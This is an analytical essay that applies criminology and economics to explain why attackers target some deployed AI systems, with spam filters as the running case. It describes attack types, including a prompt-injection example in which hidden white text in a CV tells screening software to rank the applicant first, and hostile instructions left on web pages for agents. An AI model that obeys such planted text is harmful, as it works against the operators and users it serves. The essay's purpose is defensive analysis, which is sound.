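# Which deployed AI systems attract deliberate attackers, and why

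## Attacks on AI systems and the criminology of targets

Companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to filter email, approve card payments, rank products, check identity documents and, increasingly, browse the web or run software for users. A determined person can fool almost any of these systems. Computer scientists have demonstrated this for more than twenty years, in thousands of papers on spam filters, image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots. The public record contains far fewer cases of people fooling a working system for gain, and those cases are concentrated on certain kinds of system. Spammers constantly probe email filters, for example, but nobody seems to attack apps that identify garden birds from photographs, which are probably easier to fool.

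Underreporting explains some of the gap, since a bank gains little by announcing that thieves got past its fraud model. It does not explain the bird app, though. Criminologists have spent decades studying a similar question about burglary: why burglars choose some houses over others, when a brick will break nearly any window and most households go years without a burglary. Much of what they found applies to AI, though some of it only loosely.

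### What counts as an attack

A deliberate attack on an AI system is an attempt by someone, for their own ends, to make the system act against the interests of the people who run or use it, or to take something from it that the operator did not mean to give away. The motive is usually money, but it can also be political advantage, revenge or amusement. An attack happens "in the wild" when someone with such a motive carries it out against a system in real use.

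This section excludes researchers' demonstrations. A researcher who sticks tape on a road sign to make a vision model misread it wants a publication and perhaps a fix. She can spend months on a single success, doesn't need to make money from it, and doesn't risk prison. Her result shows that the attack can work, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would bother to carry it out. Most of the literature on AI security consists of demonstrations, so it is a poor guide to what attackers do.

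Crimes that merely use AI are not attacks on AI, a distinction Tong (2025) draws in *The New Actor*. A fraudster who clones a voice to get money from a grandmother is using AI, but the target is the grandmother. Tong argues that both kinds of crime still have the structure of ordinary cybercrime, because a human intention starts the crime and humans take the proceeds and bear the legal consequences. If that is right, theories about human offenders should apply to attacks on AI with little modification. The two categories can overlap, as when a fraudster shows a computer-generated face to an automated identity check. That still counts as an attack on AI, because the fraudster has to fool a model.

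Attackers have several methods, and four of them come up again and again.

Evasion means shaping an input so that a model misjudges it. For example, a spammer might misspell the name of a drug so that the filter lets the advertisement through.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback a model learns from. A spammer might open a few hundred mailboxes, send his own advertisements to them and mark the messages as wanted, hoping that the filter will let similar ones through after its next update.

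Prompt injection is text that a language model is meant to read as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the screening software to rank them first, and it does.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Many firms do this legitimately with their own models. It becomes an attack when a company sends a rival's chatbot a vast number of questions, against the rival's terms, and trains a cheaper product on the answers. Distillation differs from other attacks because the chatbot answers as its makers intended, and the loss comes from what the questioner does with the answers.

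### Offender, target, guardian

Crime in the United States rose through the 1960s and early 1970s, even as incomes rose. Most theories of the time explained crime by the offenders' poverty, upbringing or character. In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, Cohen and Felson (1979) took the inclination to crime as given and looked at everyone else's habits. They argued that a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same place and time. Crime can therefore rise without any more criminals, if more goods worth stealing are within reach or fewer people are around to watch them. The account became known as routine activity theory because ordinary patterns of work, travel and leisure determine how often the three conditions coincide.

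A capable guardian is any person or device whose presence makes an attack likely to fail or be noticed. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, point to neighbours, doormen and co-workers, who serve as guardians far more often than police officers do and discourage theft simply by being there, often without meaning to. They attribute part of the rise in burglary in the United States and western Europe to homes that stood empty by day as more women took full-time jobs, and part to the goods themselves. They report that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year.

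A suitable target is something worth attacking that an offender can find, reach and overcome. Its suitability depends on its value, visibility, access and inertia, and Felson and Clarke insist that all four be judged from the offender's point of view. Record shops lose more copies of the latest pop hit than of a Beethoven disc at about the same price, because most thieves would rather have the hit. Visibility is exposure to offenders, as when somebody flashes cash in public or leaves valuables by a window. Access covers street layout, goods near the door and anything else that makes the target easy to get to. Inertia is mostly weight.

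Cohen and Felson checked this against what American thieves took in 1975. For every $100 that consumers spent on vehicles and parts that year, thieves took $26.44 worth. The figure was $6.82 for electronic appliances and between 8 and 12 cents for nondurable goods and for furniture. The ratio compares a year's thefts with a year's purchases and ignores everything people already owned. A car can be stolen at any time over ten years, while groceries are gone in a week, so the ratio overstates the risk to any one car. But furniture lasts about as long as a car, and the gap between the two is still more than two hundredfold, which is too large for any plausible error in police valuations to explain.

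They also compared goods by value per pound, which is roughly what matters to a thief on foot. A car tape player was worth about $30 a pound, a phonograph cartridge more than $5,000, and refrigerators and washing machines between $1 and $3. Burglars leave refrigerators behind, even though a refrigerator costs more than a tape player.

### What thieves want and how they choose

The criminologist Ronald Clarke extended the list. Thefts concentrate on a small number of "hot products", and Clarke (1999) found that these tend to be concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy to resell), or CRAVED. Clarke suspected that ease of resale might largely determine how much of a product thieves take. That would explain why thieves often take batteries and disposable razors, which almost anyone will buy. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 31*, a guide for crime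 analysts, lists both among the items most often stolen from American drugstores.

The same guide reports that among models sold in 2001–03, owners of one Cadillac Escalade pickup model made 20.2 theft claims per 1,000 vehicles, while owners of the Buick LeSabre made 0.5. Thieves targeted Escalades for their custom wheels and the Nissan Maxima, which had the next highest rate, for headlights that also fitted older Maximas. Research from the 1980s found that joyriders chose cars with fast acceleration, thieves with a buyer in mind chose Lincolns and Mercedes, and thieves who stripped cars chose Volkswagens with good radios. A car's attractiveness therefore depends on who the thief is and what they want from it.

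An AI system can attract attackers for particular parts of it, as a car can attract thieves for its wheels or headlights. A shop's customer-service chatbot may be of no interest as a chatbot, but it becomes interesting if it can issue refunds or if somebody can use the expensive language model behind it for free. Discussions of AI security tend to miss this distinction by treating "the model" as a single target.

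Both lists assume that offenders make choices. The rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish, treats offending as a series of decisions in which people pursue what they want by the means that seem to them to involve the least effort and risk. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) treat reason only as a means of satisfying desires that arise independently of it. The offender need not be clever or well informed, as long as he responds roughly to effort, risk and reward. In effect, he weighs expected profit, which is what an attacker can expect to gain after costs, failures and the risk of punishment. *Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves' Actions in Digital Environments*, which draws on interviews with security experts about data theft, distinguishes selecting a target from the choices an intruder makes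 once the attack is under way. Much technical work on AI security concerns how an intruder would get in, but far fewer people have studied why he would pick one system over another.

If offenders respond to the setting, then changing the setting should prevent some crime. Clarke calls this situational crime prevention, and it has five strategies: increase the effort, increase the risks, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. Felson and Clarke listed only four of these in 1998. Reducing provocations was added after the psychologist Richard Wortley objected that a setting can create the wish to offend as well as the opportunity, through frustration, crowding or pressure from others. Cornish and Clarke still thought that most offenders are already motivated when they enter the setting, and that treating motivation as given was a "good-enough" simplification for practical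 work. But they expanded their list of techniques from 16 to 25 to include some of his points.

The strategies are easy to restate for computers. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) compares passwords and firewalls to locks and fences, and forum members who flag bad content to watchful residents. For an AI system, identity checks on new accounts raise the effort of an attack, logs that a person reads raise the attacker's risk of being caught, and a ceiling on automatic refunds cuts the reward. Clear terms of use remove the excuse that nobody said it was forbidden. A company that advertises its model as unbreakable provokes attackers.

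Some of the best evidence that target suitability affects crime rates comes from cars and houses. Tilley, Farrell and Clarke (2015), in *Target Suitability and the Crime Drop*, cite studies from Australia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States in which car theft fell fast as electronic immobilisers and central locking spread. For England and Wales, they also compared burglaries in which the offender forced a lock or broke a door panel or window with those in which the offender found a door open, had a key or talked their way in. Between 1994 and 2003, forced entries fell by 59 per cent and the others by 28 per cent. A general loss of interest in burglary should have cut both by about the same amount, so better locks and windows probably caused much of the decline. The evidence is weaker than for cars, because the figures don't show whether security devices got better or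 just more common, and Tilley and colleagues admit that they cannot explain the American decline in burglary, which began in the 1970s.

### An AI deployment as a target

The value of a deployed AI system to an attacker is what they gain when it errs or gives something up. How advanced the model is and how much it cost to build hardly matter. A crude model that releases payments is worth more to a thief than an advanced one that summarises meetings. Clarke's point about disposal also applies, because an attacker has to sell or spend the result. There are buyers for stolen access to a paid model, but not for a photograph of a panda that a classifier has labelled as a gibbon.

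Visibility has two parts for an AI system, because the attacker has to know that a model is involved in the decision and also has to see whether an attempt worked. A spammer can open a mailbox with the provider he wants to beat and check whether his test message arrives. Someone trying to sway an insurer's internal risk model sees a changed premium weeks later, if at all, and cannot tell what changed it. A burglar seldom has this difficulty, since he sees immediately whether the window opens. Feedback therefore matters far more for AI than one would expect from the original theory.

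Access is the ability to give a system an input, a training example or a question. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, but few people besides staff can reach a model that reads sensors inside a factory. AI agents, which take actions such as browsing, running code or making payments, widen access because anyone who can publish a web page that an agent might visit can reach that agent, without having an account or knowing that the agent exists.

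Inertia applies least well to AI systems. Data weigh almost nothing, and a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Attackers face resistance instead from the number of attempts an attack needs and the work of turning a success into something useful. Distillation requires many answers, so a cap on questions per account slows it much as weight slows a thief. A waiting period before a new account can withdraw money does the same for payment fraud. By contrast, a prompt injection that works on one copy of an agent will often work on every copy, so an attacker can gain a lot with little extra work.

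The idea of a guardian applies more directly to AI systems. Guardians include the analyst who reviews suspicious payments, the software that watches for odd patterns and the customer who queries a charge. Inadvertent guardians deserve more attention than they get. A clerk who read every CV would have noticed a stray line of instructions in one of them. The firm that replaced her with a model also removed a guardian it had never recognised, much as the rise of two-job households left suburban homes empty by day. This is an analogy, and nobody has measured the size of the effect. *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme masquerades as a theory of crime* (Sutton, 2018) rejects the three elements as a truism that applies only once a crime has succeeded, but even a sceptic can use them as a list of things to inspect.

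### Meeting without a place

Cohen and Felson's theory depends on offenders and targets meeting at a particular place and time. *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (Yar, 2005) concludes that the theory applies only partly online. Physical places lie at fixed distances from one another and keep a daily rhythm, so a burglar's chances depend on who lives nearby and who is out at noon. Online, every address is about equally near, sites appear and vanish, and people come and go at all hours. Yar argues that without an ordered space and time, the theory loses the basis for its central idea of convergence. This is a serious objection, because much of the theory's power to predict comes from knowing where and when routines bring people together.

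The usual reply is that offender and target still meet online, but in another form. Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, point out that a network of devices lets them meet without being present together. A victim may open a phishing email, for example, long after the offender sent it. They also argue that such meetings are more likely online because nobody has to travel. Online places also differ in who may enter, how many others are watching and what people go there to do.

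This reply is stronger for AI systems than for people. People are online only intermittently, whereas a deployed model usually sits at a stable address, runs day and night and answers whoever can reach it. Attackers don't have to be present at the same time as their target either, because they can leave a hostile instruction on a web page for an agent to read later, or plant corrupted data for the next round of training. Access requirements, such as a verified phone number, a subscription or an employee's badge, now do most of what distance used to do in limiting who can attack. Yar's objection still has some force, because the maps and clock times that police use to anticipate burglary are of little help in anticipating an attack on a model.

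In *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) found mixed support for the theory among 9,161 people surveyed about six cybercrimes. Visibility clearly affected who became a victim. Accessibility and people's own guardianship gave varying results, while value and technical guardianship had almost no effect. The finding on value is evidence against explanations that start from what a target is worth. One likely reason for it is that criminals aim many online crimes at everybody at once. A fraudster who writes to a million addresses does not first pick out the rich people, so value would influence which scheme he runs but have little bearing on whom he hits. The survey covered individuals, and the results may well differ for organisations that run AI systems. A target's value should matter more to an attacker who must tailor his work to one bank's fraud model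 than to one whose hidden text works on any agent that reads it.

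## How an attacker weighs one target against another

An attacker may have to choose between a system that holds more money and one that is easier to reach or fool. Economists compare such unlike advantages by putting them on one scale. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time and other resources on something else. On this account, criminals can want the same things as other people but face different benefits and costs.

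Becker, an economist, wrote the expected utility of an offence as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and U a function that converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, who values a certain $100 the same as an even chance of $200, this reduces to Y − p·f, the income less the average punishment. Splitting Y into the parts that matter for an attack on a computer system gives:

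expected profit = N·s·V·m − F − N·c − q·D

In a hypothetical case, many online shops use the same AI assistant, which can send a $50 voucher to a customer who complains. An attacker believes he can develop a message that gets an undeserved voucher once in every 2,000 attempts, and he can resell each voucher for $40.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of attempts | varies |
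| s | share of attempts that succeed | 0.0005 |
| V | value taken per success | $50 |
| m | share of that value he can turn into usable money | 0.8 |
| F | cost of developing the attack | $20,000 |
| c | cost per attempt | $0.005 |
| q·D | chance of punishment times its cost | $2,000 (a 2 per cent chance of losing $100,000) |

Each attempt brings in 2 cents on average and costs half a cent, which leaves 1.5 cents towards the $22,000 that the attacker must recover. He loses $7,000 if he makes one million attempts, breaks even at about 1.47 million, and gains $53,000 at five million. He will attack only if the profit also exceeds what he could earn from his best alternative. If he could earn $60,000 in the same weeks by tricking shoppers into giving up their card numbers, he will do that instead, and the shops will not find out that an attack on their assistant would have been profitable.

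Suppose the shops improve the assistant so that the message works once in 10,000 attempts. Each attempt now brings in 0.4 cents on average and costs 0.5 cents, so more attempts mean a larger loss. Attempts lose money when the success rate s is below c/(V·m), the cost of an attempt divided by the income from a success, which is one in 8,000 here. The assistant still makes mistakes that a researcher could publish, but attackers can't profit from them.

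The formula overstates the attacker's gain because it holds q fixed, although five million attempts are easier to notice than one million, and s fixed, although the shops will probably change something once vouchers start to disappear. It also counts only money. Becker let Y include "psychic" income, so in principle V could cover amusement or revenge, but those are hard to value in money.

### Growth can turn a neglected system into a target

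The assistant can become a target without getting any weaker. Suppose few shops use it at first, and their limits on complaints allow only 200,000 attempts. The attacker would lose $19,000. If ten times as many shops adopt the assistant, the attacker can make two million attempts and earn a profit of $8,000. An operator who saw no attacks in the early years might have attributed this to the system's robustness rather than to how few shops used it.

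Attackers' interest can rise abruptly, because the development cost deters all of them until the expected return exceeds it, and then they all have a reason to attack. Customers of different companies can count toward the same threshold. A shop with a few hundred buyers may run on the same language model as thousands of other firms, and if one message works on all of them, the attacker can spread the $20,000 development cost across them.

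### Why most weaknesses go unused

Most weaknesses never reach the threshold, and a similar puzzle arose earlier in computer security. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why so few internet users came to harm when so many ignored expert advice. One survey they cite found that 90 per cent of users shared passwords across accounts and 20 per cent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates of the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year were below 5 per cent.

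An attacker on the internet usually tries one method on many people, so he earns the average over everyone he tries, including those on whom it fails. Careful users lower that average until the method is unprofitable, and careless users then escape too. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence. Security experts often compare a defence to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, which is a fair description of one determined attacker facing one victim.

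In a well-known example, 1 per cent of people use their dog's name as a banking password, and software can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If that account holds $100, he has earned a hundredth of a cent per person. If a hundred attackers use the same trick, they will all break into the same few accounts, so each can expect only a hundredth of that amount. *Small World*, a paper on such collisions, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that the problem gets worse as victims become rarer. A thief who finds a trick that always works on a public chatbot faces the same difficulty once others learn it.

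The percentages in the example are assumptions, and Florêncio and Herley had no access to criminals' accounts. Their argument also leaves out attackers who know their victim, want revenge or work for a state. But it explains several real cases that a weakest-link analysis does not. For example, researchers had found an elegant way to make a European shop terminal accept a payment card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves had little use for it because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection.

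They conclude that how common a weak practice is matters at least as much as how weak it is. People who choose bad passwords are partly protected because they choose different ones. Companies that share a language model probably have less of this protection. Their own filters and instructions restore some variety, but this may not protect them much.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) calls an attack scalable if it costs almost the same however many people it reaches, and targeted if it needs work on each target. In the formula, a scalable attack has nearly all its cost in F and a tiny c, while a targeted attack has a large c. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which covered Herley's talk, gives phishing as an example of a scalable attack, because once the equipment is running, ten million emails cost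 hardly more than five million.

Roitzsch (2010), in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, a set of slides on Herley's paper, starts from a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage effort on each person reaches only 386 people for the same $2,800, so she has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person to do equally well. Even light personalisation is hard to justify. If it multiplied the response by 4.5, the spammer could afford to spend only two-thousandths of a cent more per email, so software would have to do all the personalising.

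Herley concludes that targeted attackers need value that is both concentrated and visible. An attacker who spends $3,000 of labour on each company he tries, and can turn half of a $50,000 haul into money, must succeed in more than 12% of attempts before he starts to recover his development costs. A bank's payment model might be worth that effort, but few other AI systems would be.

An attacker also has to find the right companies. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a problem of false positives, meaning targets that take effort to attack and yield nothing. Attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of worthwhile targets exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a success. This is the c/(V·m) threshold in other symbols. If one target in a hundred is worthwhile, attacking everyone is profitable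 only if the net gain from each success is more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

Below that threshold the attacker must sort good prospects from bad, which soon becomes difficult. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes a case where one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and the attacker needs one success in 20 to cover his costs. He must then find an observable sign that is about 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. By comparison, after decades of work and millions of examples, mammograms flag about 94 per cent of cancers and about 6.5 per cent of healthy patients, a ratio of roughly 14. An attacker starts with no examples and can collect them only by attacking.

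Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that scammers tell absurd stories to put off everyone except the most gullible. Sending the first email takes little effort, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence, so scammers want replies only from likely victims. Operators of AI systems sometimes help attackers choose targets too. For example, an insurer that announces that its new model settles claims of up to $5,000 without human review tells attackers which system to try and how much they could gain from a successful claim.

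The last obstacle is m, the share of the takings that becomes usable money, which Herley thinks people underrate. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive a stolen transfer and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of passwords does. In the voucher case, if shops cancelled suspicious vouchers quickly enough to cut m from 0.8 to 0.2, the attacker's margin would fall to zero without any improvement to the AI model.

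### Old attacks last for years

Developing an attack costs a lot and repeating it costs little, so an attacker should get all they can from an old method before paying for a new one. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) turned this into a mathematical model and tested it in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. The model covers mass attackers who use exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of software flaws. An exploit earns less as users install patches. The attacker builds another only when the extra income will cover its fixed cost, which can take a long time. A second exploit for the same version of the same program is almost pointless, because it reaches computers that the first one already reaches.

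The test used records of attacks on more than a million computers running Symantec security software, with up to three years of history for each. Allodi and colleagues paired each attack with a later one and checked whether the attacker had moved on to a new flaw. About 20 per cent of pairs 1,000 days apart used the same exploit. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days. Mass attackers generally used one exploit per software version. The clear exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was essentially the first one rearranged, with different variable names. This exception fits the model because the second exploit took almost no work to make.

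Work aversion could explain why old exploits persist, but so could a shortage of people with the skill and time to write new ones. Allodi and colleagues doubt there is such a shortage because many sellers compete in underground exploit markets, but they could not observe the developers. Their fullest model also accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks reached. The persistence of old exploits is the firmer finding, and it does not depend on that model.

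Before inventing anything cleverer, attackers of AI systems will probably reuse a message or fake document that has already worked, so blocking known attacks is more useful than it looks. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once, whereas one study cited by Allodi and colleagues found that repairs can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of vulnerable computers. If the company has a repair to make, the attacker therefore has less time to earn back F.

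Published knowledge has the opposite effect. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) found that attacks on software flaws spread faster and reached more targets when a signature was public. A signature is the pattern that security software uses to recognise an attack, and it seems to help attackers build their tools too. Academic papers on fooling AI models, many of which come with code, should cut development costs in the same way. Few real attacks have followed two decades of such papers, so F is probably seldom the main deterrent to thieves, and low V and low m are more likely explanations.

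### Attackers who get the sums wrong

No attacker has a table like the one above. Becker's model of offenders, like Cornish and Clarke's, doesn't require them to have perfect knowledge, but some errors matter much more than others. In the voucher case, an attacker who thinks the chance of punishment is 2 per cent when it is really 4 per cent puts his break-even point at 1.47 million attempts instead of 1.6 million, a small error. But if he thinks s is 0.0005 when it is 0.0001, he expects to gain $53,000 from five million attempts and instead loses $27,000.

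Offenders seem to be deterred more by the certainty of punishment than by its severity. Judges have long held this view, and early estimates for seven serious crimes, using data from American states, supported it. In Becker's model this means that offenders like risk, at least over that range of punishments. Becker concluded that people who like risk will accept lower average earnings in order to take it, so the marginal criminal earns less than he would in safer legal work. The same data would also fit offenders who ignore sentences they don't expect to serve. In either case, a long sentence that is rarely imposed deters less than the product q·D suggests, and a defender gains more by raising the odds that someone notices the attack.

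Criminals' known earnings fit this unflattering picture. Herley cites estimates that put worldwide revenue at $10 million for scams in which a supposed friend is stranded abroad and at $97 million for fake antivirus software. Access to a thousand infected computers in rich countries sold for $100 to $180. These figures are more than ten years old, and ransomware has since made some gangs much richer. Larger estimates of losses from that period deserve suspicion because many came from surveys. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley calculate that one respondent in a survey of 1,000 people who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

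If most cybercriminals earn so little, they may carry on because they expect to earn more. Herley suspects that people who sell infrastructure to other criminals keep much of the money. The seller of a phishing kit profits whether or not his customers do, so he has reason to exaggerate what they will earn, and exaggerated press reports make his claims more believable. Attackers with inflated expectations may target systems that are not worth attacking according to the formula.

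Florêncio and Herley expect attackers to repeat and copy an attack that makes money and to abandon one that does not. Losses can therefore drive attackers away from unprofitable targets, even if no individual attacker calculates well. A burst of attempts on a newly launched chatbot is weak evidence that attacking it is profitable, but a year of steady attempts suggests that somebody is making money from them.

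Uncertainty itself also puts people off. Most people would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, a preference the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Similarly, a criminal who knows roughly what a thousand phishing emails bring in may prefer sending them to attacking an unfamiliar AI system. This may protect new kinds of deployment for a while, even when attacking them would pay, but the protection would end once somebody succeeded and talked about it.

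### Cheaper attacks with AI tools

AI tools can write code, draft messages and try variations, so they should lower both F and c. The two reductions have different effects.

| Change to the voucher case | Margin per attempt | Fixed costs to recover | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 cents | $22,000 | 1.47 million |
| F falls to $2,000 | 1.5 cents | $4,000 | 267,000 |
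| s is 0.0001 and F falls to $2,000 | −0.1 cents | $4,000 | no number is enough |
| s is 0.0001 and c falls to $0.001 | 0.3 cents | $22,000 | 7.3 million |

When attacks become cheaper to develop, small systems that were not worth the trouble before become worth attacking. But an attack that loses money on each attempt will stay unprofitable unless the attempts themselves become cheaper and the attacker can make a great many of them.

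Cheap language models also blur Herley's distinction between mass and targeted attacks. If a model costs 10 cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, a 200-token personal message costs two-thousandths of a cent. That is exactly the most the spammer in Roitzsch's example could afford, leaving nothing for researching the recipient. Attackers can spend far more when each success is worth more. In the voucher case, personalisation that multiplied the success rate by 4.5 would be worth up to 7 cents per attempt, thousands of times the price of the message.

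Criminals appear to use these tools less ambitiously than the arithmetic suggests. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security company's study of underground markets, describes criminals using AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages, translating, debugging code and forging documents. It also finds that attackers have not taken up fully autonomous hacking as widely as people expected. This finding is easier to believe because Rapid7 sells protection and would gain from a more alarming one.

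The tools are often poor. Many are thin wrappers around public models, and some are scams on the buyer. Tools with none of the original code still circulate under the name WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that its creator shut down in 2023. net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, a column on the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, mentions models for writing scams and making deepfakes from $30 a month, while Rapid7 puts professional systems in the thousands of dollars. Even the more expensive ones look cheap next to an F of $20,000, but a subscription does not include a finished attack on a particular target.

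Some effects change other parts of the formula. Criminals who have stolen a company's files can use a model to pick out the documents worth selling or using for extortion, which raises m. Rapid7 also describes BruteForceAI, a program that uses language models to study login pages and make fewer, better-aimed attempts. That raises s and probably lowers q, because fewer attempts are harder to notice. A criminal who works through a stolen AI account shifts part of c to the account's owner.

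The workshop column also describes a study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, which found that "vibe coding", having a model write software from plain-language instructions, had made little difference to the cybercrime business so far. This is what one would expect if attackers are as work-averse as Allodi describes, because criminals at the lower end already rented or copied automated tools and spent almost nothing on development before the models arrived. AI help should matter more where no ready-made tool exists, as with a newly deployed AI agent. Results about early adopters may also go out of date quickly because the models keep improving.

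Criminals may not necessarily turn to attacking AI systems even if costs fall steeply. Most of the uses that Rapid7 lists are ways of deceiving people, and criminals have long preferred human victims. A model that can write a flawless fake bank letter in forty languages makes fraud against people more profitable too. An AI system will draw more attackers only if the tools increase the profit from attacking it by more than they increase the profit from defrauding its users.

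## Small gains at large volume: spam and malware filters

Email spam filters were probably the first machine-learning systems that people attacked every day for money. Spammers earn nothing from messages that the filter stops. The same filter screens all their targets, so a trick that beats it improves their returns on the whole mailing. They write the entire input themselves, and a failed attempt costs them a tiny fraction of a cent and almost never interests the police.

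A spammer can also test messages before sending them, using his own mailbox or a free filter installed at home. Dark Reading's *Researchers who temporarily disrupted Cutwail/Pushdo last year now shed light* describes spammers doing this with Cutwail, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one group's remote control). If a filter caught a draft, they reworked it until it passed, then sent it. Cutwail sent 87.7 billion emails in less than a month in the summer of 2010.

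### What a spam campaign earned

For years nobody outside the spam business knew how much it earned. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues found out in *Spamalytics* (2008) by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. They let Storm infect their own computers, which then relayed orders from its operators to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers replaced the links in these orders with links to their own copies of the spammers' websites. Their fake pharmacy let visitors fill a basket but showed an error page when they tried to pay. Storm would have sent the emails to the same people without the researchers' involvement.

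The pharmacy campaign covered 26 days in the spring of 2008 and went to 347.6 million addresses. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of the messages, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, which in all but one case was a "male-enhancement" product. The orders came to $2,731.88. (Roitzsch's spammer, with his 350 million emails and $2,800, is this campaign in round numbers.) These figures fit the expected-profit formula as follows:

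| Term | Value in the pharmacy campaign |
|---|---|
| N, emails sent | 347.6 million |
| s, share that led to an order | 1 in 12.4 million |
| V, average order | $97.57 |
| m, share the spammer keeps | 0.5, the top of the usual range of pharmacy commissions |
| c, retail price of sending one email | $0.00008, or $80 per million |
| Income, N·s·V·m | $1,366 |
| Sending cost, N·c | $27,800 |

A spammer who paid the going rate would have lost about $26,400, not counting fixed costs or punishment. He would have broken even only if sending had cost $3.93 per million messages, about a twentieth of that rate.

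Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues infer that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves, partly because its address lists had almost the same mix of email providers as the campaigns that spread Storm. For an owner, c is close to zero and the main cost is F, which they guess is the cost of two or three good programmers. They estimate that they observed about 1.5 per cent of the botnet. If the whole botnet performed the same way for a full year, the pharmacy would sell about $3.5 million of goods and the spammers would keep $1.75 million. After paying three programmers a hypothetical $200,000 each, they would still have more than $1 million.

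That estimate rests on 28 sales. Chance alone could put the true rate between about 19 and 40 sales for a mailing of that size, or $2.4 million to $5 million in annual sales. Kanich and colleagues also warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. The conclusion that a buyer of spam delivery would lose money is much safer, because the gap is twentyfold.

Storm's other two campaigns offered a program for viewing an electronic postcard that actually infected the computer. The researchers replaced it with a harmless program that only reported back when someone ran it. This happened 541 times from about 124 million emails, more than fifty times the rate of pharmacy sales. This suggests the real campaigns recruited between 3,500 and 8,500 new computers a day, so getting past filters also supplied the machines that made the next mailing nearly free.

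In test accounts, Gmail put about one pharmacy spam message in 15,000 in the inbox, and a commercial filter at the researchers' department let through about one in 760. One short campaign is too little evidence to rank the two products. A spammer's income from a provider's users should rise roughly in proportion to the share of messages that reach them, so a trick that raised that share from one in 15,000 to one in 150 would multiply the income by about a hundred. Few other attacks on an AI system offer so large a gain from a change of wording.

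Filters also changed the spam trade. Mail servers began refusing messages from known spamming addresses, so spammers moved to botnets. When filters began to examine content, spammers wrote software that varied every copy of a message, and they sent more copies. Some of the steadier income seems to have gone to the people who ran the botnets. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, in *The Underground Economy of Spam*, estimated that Cutwail's operators, who rented their botnet to spammers, had made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million since June 2009.

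### Innocent words

The learning filters of the early 2000s mostly judged a message by its words. The commonest kind, a naive Bayes filter, gave each message a score:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

With logarithms to base 10, a word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds 1 to the score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts 1. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore use fewer words that are common in spam or add more that are common in legitimate mail. In 2003 Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay had done much to popularise such filters, saw spammers trying both, but he reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter still caught more than 99.7 per cent of spam. He had argued that the words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate are the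 names of friends and the jargon of their work, which a stranger cannot guess.

Graham-Cumming (2006) noted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that companies selling other kinds of filter said added words would defeat a Bayesian one, while makers of Bayesian filters disagreed. Graham-Cumming, who worked on a free Bayesian filter called POPFile, had tested this in 2004. When he padded a spam message with random words, 0.04 per cent of the copies got through. He then put a hidden image in each message so that he could see which ones arrived, and after sending 10,000 messages to a single user he had a short list of words that worked. Blocking remote images would have prevented this, and no spammer would send 10,000 test messages to reach one user.

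In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as sharply as possible. Lowd and Meek then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to a message to get half of the blocked spam through.

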